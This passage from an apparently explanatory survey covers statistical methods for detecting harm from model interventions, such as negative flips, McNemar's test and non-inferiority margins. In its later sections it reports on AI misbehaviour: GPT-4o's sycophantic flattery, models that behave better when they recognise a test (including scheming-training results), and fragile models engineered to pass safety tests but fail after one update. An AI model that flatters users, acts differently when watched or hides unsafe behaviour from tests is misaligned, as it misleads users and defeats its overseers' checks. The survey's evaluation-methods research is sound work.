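where x is the request, τ₁ and τ₂ are two settings in which it appears, f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures how far apart the two results are. When f was the model's output, the training worked, and frustration fell almost to zero. When f was something inside the model, such as its activations or the pattern of attention between tokens, the share of highly distressed replies rose above the untouched model's in all three versions. The model also issued the command to delete itself at least as often as before.

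One of those three versions had done well in another test, where facts about a notorious person lead the model to adopt that person's identity. It stopped the model from doing so entirely, but it also made the model's behaviour worse when the facts were about harmless people. The frustration results cover only one model, because few others show the problem. They are still a good reason to compare each version of a method with the untouched model, since an average over all four versions would have hidden both the success and the failures.

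### A safety instruction in sixteen languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested a safety instruction in simulated groups and reported that it helped in English but did harm in Japanese. Fukui calls this effect "alignment backfire".

In each simulation, ten copies of a language model played people living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, a script introduced sexual pressure, punishment for those who resisted and finally an order to keep silent. Fukui varied how many copies, from none to all ten, had an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse to take part in harmful or coercive situations and to protect vulnerable people. Each setting ran 15 times per language. The first study used Llama 3.3 70B.

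Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, scored each run with an index of "collective pathology":

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

Each z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. The counts come mostly from keyword lists. The effect size, g, is the difference in the index between groups where everyone had the instruction and groups where nobody did, divided by the standard deviation. A negative g means the instruction helped. A later study repeated the test on two other models, with ten runs per setting.

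| Language | Model | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | −3.24 to −1.06 |
| English | GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −2.38 to −0.45 |
| English | Qwen3-Next 80B | −0.62 | −1.64 to 0.21 |
| Japanese | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.77 | 0.06 to 1.92 |
| Japanese | GPT-4o-mini | −0.50 | −1.27 to 0.37 |
| Japanese | Qwen3-Next 80B | −0.14 | −1.10 to 0.68 |

In English, the instruction clearly helped in two of the three models. The harm in Japanese appeared only in Llama, and the confidence interval for that effect nearly reaches zero. Fukui accepts that the Japanese result is specific to Llama.

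Fukui also ran 1,174 simulations with Llama in 16 languages. With the instruction, the index rose most in Dutch, Italian and French, less in Japanese and Arabic, and very little in Thai, Chinese and Korean. It fell in English, Russian, Turkish, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The fall was significant across those eight languages taken together, but the rise across the other eight was not. This is good evidence that the instruction failed to help in some languages, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

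Even for Japanese, whether the model got worse depends on which index is used. The instruction worked by two measures. Llama's groups produced 1.63 times as much protective speech in Japanese with it as without it, and when the script ordered silence, the refusal rate was 74% with it and 52% without it. In the 16-language study, the split between the two sets of languages came from private thoughts, and sexual content and protective speech did not differ significantly. An agent that writes a private note about how wrong the situation is and then refuses to take part gets a worse score than one that refuses without the note.

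Fukui replies that about 89% of the protective speech in the Japanese runs appealed to group harmony, for instance by urging everyone to support each other, compared with 41% in English. Such remarks don't challenge whoever is doing the harm. That is a fair point about the quality of the protection, but the Japanese share was 89% with and without the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause it.

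A second index, for "dissociation", rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages. The index adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content, so an instruction that succeeded in increasing protective speech and reducing sexual content would raise it. The rise is therefore hard to count as harm.

Fukui then tried to fix the Japanese result by also telling the agents to address people by name. One version scored worse than no instruction (g = 0.77, p = 0.04). The other scored somewhat worse than the original safety instruction, but that difference could easily be chance (confidence interval −0.41 to 1.16).

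The experiment has other weaknesses. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the first, which found the Japanese effect, was exploratory. In the later study, the instruction did not reliably increase protective speech in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen, so its effect on those models is unclear. No native speakers checked the translated scripts and keyword lists. A group of ten chatbots following a script about coercion also differs greatly from most real uses of a language model.

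Fukui kept the safety instruction in English for every language because developers often do the same. Llama's trouble in Japanese may therefore have come from mixing two languages rather than from anything about Japanese conversation. Repeating the Japanese runs with the instruction translated into Japanese would help settle this, but none of the four studies did so.

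## How can harm be counted when the average improves?

An average score can rise while many individual answers get worse, as long as more answers get better. To count both, a tester runs each prompt through the original model and the changed model and marks every answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the original model fails 60 of 1,000 prompts. The intervention fixes 40 of those failures but makes 30 acceptable answers unacceptable.

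| | Acceptable after | Unacceptable after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with the untouched model | 910 (unchanged) | 30 (newly broken) | 940 |
| Unacceptable with the untouched model | 40 (fixed) | 20 (unchanged) | 60 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The changed model fails 50 prompts instead of 60. If f is the number fixed, b the number broken and N the number of prompts, then

net effect = (f − b)/N = (40 − 30)/1,000 = 1 percentage point

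harm rate = b/N = 30/1,000 = 3%

The net effect does not determine the harm rate. The net effect would also be 1 point if the intervention fixed 10 answers and broke none, or if it fixed all 60 failures and broke 50 other answers. The two totals, 60 and 50, therefore show only that the harm rate is between 0% and 5%.

The gap between the two measures can be large. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. One method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 5.6 points on 1,163 mathematics problems, but the trained model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems it had solved before. The team had picked problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for the model, so the loss on ordinary problems would probably be smaller.

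### Negative flips in model updates

Researchers who study model updates have for years counted the correct answers that updates break. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an example that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all examples that flip this way, which is the harm rate if the old model is treated as the untouched one. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to security and points out that an updated model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on examples the old model got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes a training method to reduce negative flips when models learn new categories.

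Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, applied the same method to search programs that find documents for a language model. On 3,452 questions, the old program found a relevant passage for 1,600 and its replacement for 2,959. The replacement succeeded on 1,422 questions where the old program had failed, but failed on 63 where the old program had succeeded. Those 63 are 1.8% of all the questions, or 3.9% of the 1,600 for which the old program succeeded, which is the figure Irankhah and Arif use. Either denominator is reasonable, but the choice has to be stated. In the worked example the choice hardly matters (3.0% or 3.2%), because the untouched model rarely fails.

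Combining the old and new rankings cut the number of broken questions from 63 to 12, but it also reduced the net gain from 1,359 questions to 997. If users mostly notice when something stops working, the combination may be the better choice, even though the new program alone has the higher average.

### What medicine has to estimate

Medical researchers cannot fill in a table like the one above. *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and that researchers see only one of them. If the worked example had been a drug trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the researchers would have seen 60 failures in one group and 50 in the other, but not that the drug prevented 40 failures and caused 30. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), even a randomised trial generally cannot identify the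 share of patients who do worse because of a treatment. Without further assumptions, the researchers in this example could conclude only that the share was between 0% and 5%.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, face this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which action to take in each situation. They define the harm rate of action a, compared with a baseline action a′, for patients in condition x as

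HR = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | X = x)

where Y is the outcome and higher is better. In their invented example, four patients each need two treatment decisions. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but leaves patients worse off than medication would have in half of the cases. Choosing surgery first and medication second gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

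With real patients, they have to assume how closely a person's two potential outcomes are correlated. Suppose both outcomes are normally distributed with the same spread, and the treatment raises the average by half a standard deviation. Their formula gives a harm rate of 36% if the correlation is zero and 13% if it is 0.9. No amount of data can show which correlation is right, because nobody ever sees both outcomes for one patient, so they recommend trying a range.

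Their method subtracts a penalty for harm from the outcome that the program tries to maximise. On records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, assuming no correlation, the mildest penalty cut the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to 12.2%, but it also lowered the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.32. They also define a harm value, which measures how much worse the outcomes are. A count of broken answers doesn't measure this, because it treats a clumsy sentence and a dangerous instruction the same.

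### McNemar's test

A tester of language models can observe both outcomes, but still has to ask whether 40 fixed and 30 broken answers are evidence of a real net gain. McNemar's test uses only the 70 prompts whose result changed. If the intervention were equally likely to fix and to break an answer, about 35 of the 70 changes would go each way. The statistic is

(f − b)²/(f + b) = (40 − 30)²/70 = 1.43

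which gives a p-value of about 0.23. In other words, if fixes and breaks were equally likely, an imbalance at least this large would occur almost a quarter of the time. A common variant, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. It gives a statistic of 1.16 and a p-value of about 0.28. The exact version, which *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains in terms of fixes and breaks, treats each changed case as a coin toss and gives nearly the same p-value.

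The net gain could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to +2.6 points. But the test does not measure the harm rate. If the intervention fixed 300 answers and broke 300, the statistic would be zero and the p-value 1, even though the intervention had broken almost a third of the answers. A significant gain would not rule out harm either, as the 63 broken questions in Irankhah and Arif's study show.

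### Running the untouched model against itself

Some of the 30 broken answers may be due to chance. If a model answers a prompt acceptably with probability p, the chance that one run succeeds and the next fails is p(1 − p). For p = 0.9 this is 9%, so running 1,000 such prompts twice without any intervention would produce about 90 "broken" answers and 90 "fixed" ones.

An average can completely hide changes on individual items. In a retest reported in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items the first time and 8 the second. Although the totals were close, it gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 items.

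Turning off random sampling doesn't remove all variation between runs. Xu and colleagues did this with an untrained model and tested it twice on the same 200 mathematics problems. In the second run, 9 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes several requests together, producing small rounding differences that occasionally change a word. When the team sent the requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

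A tester can measure these chance flips by running the untouched model several times on the same prompts and comparing the runs. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, did this with a small model and 3,380 questions. Restarting the model flipped 1.38% of the answers between right and wrong, and sending the questions in a different order flipped 1.72%. The runs were identical with software that removes the effect of batching.

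One rerun is not enough to estimate the chance flip rate reliably. Rane's three pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane used only the pair with the fewest differences as the baseline, the acceptance test rejected an unchanged model, so Rane recommends at least three runs. The rate also depends on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that two runs disagreed in 5.37% of cases overall, but the figure ranged from 0% to 10.88% across models.

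The same problem affects models that judge whether an answer is safe. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) runs each prompt three times to estimate how often a judge changes its verdict by chance. Without that estimate, a chance change in the verdict could be mistaken for an answer becoming unsafe.

The next step is to subtract the flips that happen by chance. If a second run of the untouched model in the worked example breaks 12 answers and fixes 12 relative to the first, the intervention accounts for about 18 of the broken answers and 28 of the fixed ones. The net gain is still 10, because chance breaks as many answers as it fixes, on average.

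This correction can reverse the conclusion about harm. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that briefly takes over from a robot's control program when the robot stalls. In a hammering task, 29.1% of the attempts that had succeeded without the system failed with it, but 36.8% of the same attempts failed when repeated without it. Fewer attempts therefore failed with the system than would have failed by chance. Chance also explained much of the apparent success, since the system rescued 63.5% of failed attempts, but 43.2% of them succeeded when repeated without it. The system still raised the overall success rate by 13.5 percentage points.

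Subtraction has a weakness, though. Let p₀ be the chance of an acceptable answer from the untouched model and p₁ the chance after the intervention. For each prompt, the broken rate minus the chance rate is

p₀(1 − p₁) − p₀(1 − p₀) = p₀(p₀ − p₁)

The raw harm rate minus the chance rate is negative for prompts that improved, so those prompts cancel out some of the harm on others. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of a good response from 0.9 to 0.7 on half the prompts and raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 on the other half. The raw harm rate is 17% and the chance rate is 15%, so the difference is only 2%, even though responses got clearly worse on half the prompts.

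A tester can avoid this by sampling many answers to each prompt and comparing success rates prompt by prompt. When Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem, they counted one broken problem and no fixed ones for the untrained model on the same 200 problems, instead of 9 and 6. Success rates on 58 of the 106 problems lost in self-training fell by more than any change they saw between runs of the untrained model, so chance alone is a poor explanation for most of the losses.

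Sampling more answers for each question also makes averages more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. On a test of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers cut the smallest detectable difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

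When an intervention involves training, its results also vary by chance between training runs with different random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this variation was roughly twice as large as the variation from sampling. In Xu and colleagues' study, one self-training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs that differed only in the seed. Comparing the untouched model with itself cannot reveal this variation, so the developer also has to repeat the training.

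### When a difference is not significant

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested an intervention that improved the average but may have made some answers less safe. The researchers put a description of the user's current state, such as how focused or tired the person was, before the conversation, and in one version they added instructions on how to adapt to that state. Their company, Area2, developed the format. For all four models tested, human raters tended to prefer responses from the version with instructions to the same model's ordinary responses, and the preference was clear for two models.

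Raters also checked for safety failures, such as telling someone with symptoms of a stroke to wait. They found 6 failures in 72 cases with the instructions and 1 in 72 without them. The failure rate was 6.9 percentage points higher with the instructions (95% confidence interval −0.6 to +15.7). Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts in two separate groups, gives a p-value of 0.116.

The interval includes zero, but it also includes a rise of 15 points, which no developer would accept, so it would be a mistake to report "no effect on safety". The result is inconclusive because there were so few failures. Even if the raters had judged the same 72 cases both ways and found five newly broken and none fixed, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. A reliable test of a difference this large would need two or three times as many cases. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues claim neither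 harm nor safety and treat the result as a reason for further study, which seems right. The warning from the small lorcainide trial was inconclusive in the same way.

To show that an intervention does no meaningful harm, a developer needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that will still count as acceptable. The developer sets the margin, Δ, before the test and then checks whether

lower end of the confidence interval for (changed − untouched) > −Δ

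The table applies a margin of 2 points to three cases. The second case has the same proportions as the worked example but a tenth of the prompts, with 4 fixed and 3 broken.

| Case | Change in acceptable answers (points) | 95% confidence interval | Significant? | Loss of 2 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 1,000 prompts | +1.0 | −0.6 to +2.6 | No | Yes |
| Same proportions, 100 prompts | +1.0 | −4.2 to +6.2 | No | No |
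| PresenceBench, 72 cases in each group | −6.9 | −15.7 to +0.6 | No | No |

None of the three differences is significant, but only the first is evidence against a meaningful average loss. A small enough study will almost never find a significant difference, so a developer who treats "not significant" as "safe" has a reason to test less.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on safety questions, both directly and inside software that adds extra steps, with a margin of 2 points in either direction set in advance. In one set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the first answer for safety. This lowered the safety score across all models by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. Some individual models changed more. On the multiple-choice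 tests, GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points and Llama 4 gained 4.5. A developer therefore needs to apply the margin to the model it plans to release.

The right margin depends on how bad a failure would be, and no formula gives it. A wide margin makes the test easy to pass. Sheng and colleagues used a margin of 5 points, more than a third the size of the only clear effect they found. They warn that, with that margin, "equivalent" means only that they could not distinguish the two methods on their benchmark.

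A margin on the average does not limit the harm rate either. Rane tested a shortcut that saves memory by storing a model's intermediate results less precisely. Compared with one run of the original set-up, it fixed 63 answers and broke 61, so accuracy barely changed and the shortcut easily passed a 1-point margin. But 3.36% of answers changed between right and wrong, about twice the rate from reordering the questions. A developer who cares about broken answers needs a second limit, on the harm rate itself. In the worked example, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is about 2.1% to 4.3%, so before any correction for chance flips, the intervention would fail a 2% limit despite its better average. Some steering researchers set a similar limit in advance, called a capability budget, on how much steering may reduce general ability.

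### Rare failures

The most serious failures may be so rare that a test finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test with 0 failures in 300 cases is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. If a chatbot answers a million similar requests a day, that could mean 10,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

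In PresenceBench, GPT-5.6 Terra had no safety failures in 90 cases. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.3% on its failure rate. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report 4.0% because they use a slightly stricter two-sided interval. Either way, the result does not show that the model is safe. The rule of three also gives an upper limit on the harm rate when an intervention breaks no answers.

Small samples can also produce false alarms. Xu and colleagues first tested whether self-training had weakened refusals with only 10 prompts and saw a drop of 10 points, which disappeared when they used 50. Three later measurements showed drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. They concluded that any change was smaller than about 11 points. That is more useful than reporting "no effect" because a developer can see how much harm the test could have missed.

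### Testing many side effects

Developers who test for many kinds of harm may appear to find some by chance. The SteerScope suite measures eleven side effects. If steering changed none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%.

Holm's method is a common correction for running multiple tests. For k tests, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In PresenceBench, this correction raised the p-value for the safety difference from 0.116 to 0.579.

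Correcting for multiple tests makes sense when claiming a discovery, but it can be dangerous when looking for harm. Each added test makes the others less likely to detect harm, so a developer could hide a real side effect by adding dozens of irrelevant tests. Naming the few most important side effects in advance and correcting only within that group reduces this risk. The report should also keep the original confidence intervals, because a p-value of 0.579 looks far more reassuring than a possible rise of 15.7 points.

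Non-inferiority tests need no correction for the number of tests if the developer claims that all eleven side effects are within their margins. The intervention has to pass every test, so adding tests makes a false claim of safety less likely. But a harmless intervention also becomes more likely to fail. If each test has a 90% chance of passing a harmless intervention and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all eleven is only 31%. To raise that chance, the developer needs more prompts for each test.

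## When can a comparison with the untouched model give the wrong answer?

Testing more prompts makes a comparison more precise, but it doesn't help if the test errs in the same direction every time. Let Q be the quality the developer cares about, S the score on the test and e the gap between them. With 0 for the untouched model and 1 for the changed one,

S₁ − S₀ = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

Errors cancel if the test overrates both versions equally, but the comparison can go wrong if the intervention changes the test's error as well as the model's quality. In the small Qwen replication, for example, the researcher dropped incoherent answers before scoring, and the fine-tuned model gave more of them in one condition. The test can also leave out the cases that matter, as when the standard questions missed conditional misalignment.

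### When the score rewards the worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, this general update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. It was not a safety fix. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained more fully how the update had passed its tests.

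Scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The company decided the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts and completed the release on 25 April.

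The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and the next day began returning users to the previous version.

The update added a training reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings were also one of the measures in the A/B test that compared the new model with the existing one. A model trained to win approval tends to score well on such a measure whether or not its answers are good for people, so the test favoured the new model partly for the wrong reason.

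OpenAI also reports that each change had looked beneficial individually. That gave little reassurance about the whole update, because

effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B + interaction

and only a test of the combined model includes the interaction. OpenAI did test the combined model, but with measures that missed the problem.

OpenAI had not tested directly for sycophancy. It said it would add such tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. A specific test only catches a fault that someone has thought of, so OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight. That seems sensible, though the company does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

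### When the intervention changes how often the model recognises a test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the test cases that it takes for real use, but in only 2% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises one case in ten, its measured rate of misbehaviour is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

An intervention that only raised recognition to five cases in ten would lower the rate to 11%, but the model would behave exactly as before in real use. These figures are invented, but the problem came up in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception.

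*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) summarises a problem with the results of a study that trained models against scheming, which means pursuing an aim while hiding it from the people in charge. The training appeared to reduce covert actions, which are actions a model conceals. The study's researchers then changed what the models' written reasoning said about being tested, to see whether recognising the test had contributed. Reasoning about a test made covert actions less common, so part of the measured improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

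The study also found that models mentioned that they were being tested much more often after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities, without any training against scheming. So safety training may not be the reason a model recognizes tests more often, and a matched training run would help to separate its effect from that of other training. The safety training may still have worked, but these results don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

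Training can change how often a model mentions that it is being tested. Olmo 3.1 32B Think differs from Olmo 3 32B Think only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data, yet it mentions being tested roughly twice as often. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked these mentions across training stages, sampling eight answers to each of 444 safety prompts. The mentions were common after instruction tuning, fell sharply after DPO, and rose by about half during reinforcement learning. The error that test recognition introduces into a comparison can therefore grow or shrink from one stage of training to the next.

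Mentions alone probably cannot explain a large gain in safety. In an earlier study by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, as Bharadwaj and Kirk summarise it, models mentioned being tested in about 3% to 6% of answers. They refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in the others. Even if an intervention doubled the mentions from 3% to 6% and each one raised the chance of refusal by the full 18 points, overall refusal would rise by only

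0.03 × 18 ≈ 0.5 points

The 18-point figure may be too high, because prompts that look like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared answers to the same question with and without a mention of testing. The gap in refusals varied a lot during training and seemed to grow during reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, since adding or removing these mentions had little effect on several open models but raised refusals in one, Kimi K2.5.

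Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, point out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there will be no real consequences. In experiments on open models, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that presenting requests as hypothetical reduced firm refusals by 5.8 points. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting the kinds of recognition separately rather than as one total, because they go with different behaviour.

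The larger uncertainty is about models recognizing an evaluation without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two releases of Claude.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

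Counting only the mentions would have suggested that recognition had fallen. Asking the model afterwards is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a thought that the model did not have when it gave its original answer.

A model can still behave differently in tests after mentions of being tested are removed from its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently in tests. They resampled one model's reasoning until it no longer mentioned a test, but its code still differed by 7 points between tests and apparent real use. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

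Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's activations whether it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. Ten linear probes and two other kinds of tool all failed to predict the sign consistently from the model's activations. However, the sign is an imperfect label for recognition. It appeared in 5% of answers on HarmBench, whereas the original model had mentioned the purpose of the test in 14%, so some of the tools' apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels.

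Researchers can also suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. If that summary is right, recognising tests is unlikely to be the only reason for the newer model's better results.

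But suppression is itself a form of steering, so it needs to be compared with a sham vector of matched strength. Anthropic's assessment is fairly reassuring so far. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on behaviour. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that models do not always say so when they recognise a test.

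A tester should therefore measure how often both versions recognise that they are being tested, by counting how often they mention it and by asking them afterwards, and report the results beside the safety scores. Aranguri, in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, estimates the rate of mentions from the probability that a model gives to sentences about being tested. This takes 10 to 100 times fewer samples than waiting for the model to write such a sentence. If recognition differs between the versions, the tester can compare them on more realistic prompts or look at how each behaves in real use.

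### When the score has no room to move

Heidari and colleagues also built a steering vector to make models more or less likely to talk about being tested. A second model scored each answer from 0 (no sign that the model recognizes the test) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test). Without steering, average scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.069 across the models and training stages they tested. These are the results for three of the models.

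| Model | Average without steering | Largest rise with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.029 | about 1.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.069 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.058 | about 0.2 |

A score cannot fall below zero, so the middle column also shows the largest fall that steering could have produced. For Qwen3 8B, the rise was about 50 times as large as the largest possible fall. Only 27 of the model's 1,000 unsteered answers scored above zero, so the fact that steering in the opposite direction did not consistently lower the scores is almost no evidence of whether it worked, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

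Safety tests often can't show that an intervention helps, because well-trained models already refuse nearly every plainly harmful request. In Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment, the unsteered models complied with none of the harmful requests, so the test could show that steering made models less safe but not that it made them safer.

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are already so near the top of the scale that they have little room to rise. It can hide improvements when higher scores are better, or increases in danger when the score measures a danger. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1, without its usual refusals, could run an online influence campaign. It called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that scores were already near the top.

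Testers can also create a floor by choosing prompts that the untouched model failed. Suppose it fails each of 1,000 prompts half the time, at random. After one run, the tester keeps the 500 or so failures and records a baseline success rate of zero. The same model would succeed on about 250 of them in a second run, so doing nothing would appear to fix half the failures. Testers can avoid this by using one run to choose the prompts and a separate run to measure the untouched model's baseline.

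For an ordinary floor or ceiling effect, the tester needs prompts of mixed difficulty, so that the untouched model passes some and fails others. Alternatively, the tester can measure the probability of a bad answer instead of waiting for one, which can reveal changes in failures too rare to appear in the sample.

Making the scoring more sensitive to get around the floor effect can backfire. Heidari and colleagues rescored their unsteered answers from 0 to 100 with looser instructions. For the Olmo models after instruction tuning, the share of answers scoring above zero rose from 3–6% to 57–67%, but the new scores were mostly measuring something else. The team read 80 answers that had scored zero on the first scale and at least 75 on the second. Only four explicitly mentioned a test, and most of the others were reasoning about the instructions or the role the model had to play.

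### When a later update reverses the result

Developers often train a model further after testing it, and so do customers with access to the weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee how it will behave after such an update.

The proof starts with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a prompt x and an unacceptable answer y. A model f passes if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. To count as robust, it must still pass after one training step on a given set of data, whatever the step size. The proof relies on the fact that models with different weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training.

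Two versions of a model can give identical outputs and still respond differently to the same training. For example, a model with two weights and output w₂w₁x returns x for every input if w₁ = w₂ = 1, and also if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so no prompt can distinguish the two versions. Both versions then train for one step on the example x = 1 with a target of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. Each weight's gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight. In the first version, both weights rise to 1.01 and the output becomes 1.02. In the second, w₁ barely changes but w₂ doubles to 0.2, and the output becomes 2.00.

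In a real network, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and for any invertible matrix A,

W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

Bakman and colleagues show that someone can choose A so that one step on harmless data produces a particular forbidden answer, if the network has enough spare capacity. They also state that a layer with h hidden units can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden answers this way.

They also trained two language models to pass safety tests but fail them after an update. The table gives the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that Mistral 7B answered safely. Each update was a single training step on harmless data.

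| | Original model (%) | Fragile model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 85.2 | 94.8 | +9.6 |
| General instructions used to build the fragile model | 80.9 | 4.4 | −76.5 |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 85.1 | 23.2 | −61.9 |
| Instructions from a different collection | 78.8 | 8.0 | −70.8 |
| School mathematics | 78.6 | 85.3 | +6.7 |

If a safety intervention had produced the fragile model, a comparison with the untouched model would have shown a gain of almost ten points. But after one update on general instructions, the fragile model was far worse. A developer who tried only the update in the mathematics row would have missed the problem.

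The proof assumes that the tester can send any number of prompts but cannot inspect the weights or try the update. It also sets a very strict standard, counting a single forbidden answer after a step of any size as a failure. Its most important limit is that it shows fragile models can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. The original models stayed mostly stable after one step, and Bakman and colleagues leave open how often such extreme fragility arises naturally. Less extreme cases do occur. For example, brief further training restored the hazardous knowledge that RMU had removed from Llama 3.1 8B.

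The fragile language models were not built with the exact construction in the proof, so a thorough enough test of their outputs might have found a difference. Examining activations can also help, as it did with the unlearned models whose scores matched the reference but whose activations differed. The most direct check is to give the changed and untouched models the same few harmless updates, using several kinds of data, and then compare them again. A company that keeps its weights private can choose updates like the ones it plans to make, while one that publishes them has to guess what updates other people will make.

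## Which test designs would catch harm reliably?

Many of the harmful interventions described so far had passed a test. Usually the test measured only the target effect or checked for side effects on the wrong prompts. Usually, too, nobody had decided beforehand which results would mean leaving the model alone. Raj's steering study, published in November 2026, avoids most of these problems, and its design would suit other interventions.

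### A procedure that can choose no steering

Raj steered four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The study covered seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, hallucination and refusal, and Raj tried both to increase and to decrease each one, which makes 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 cases. Each case went through five steps:

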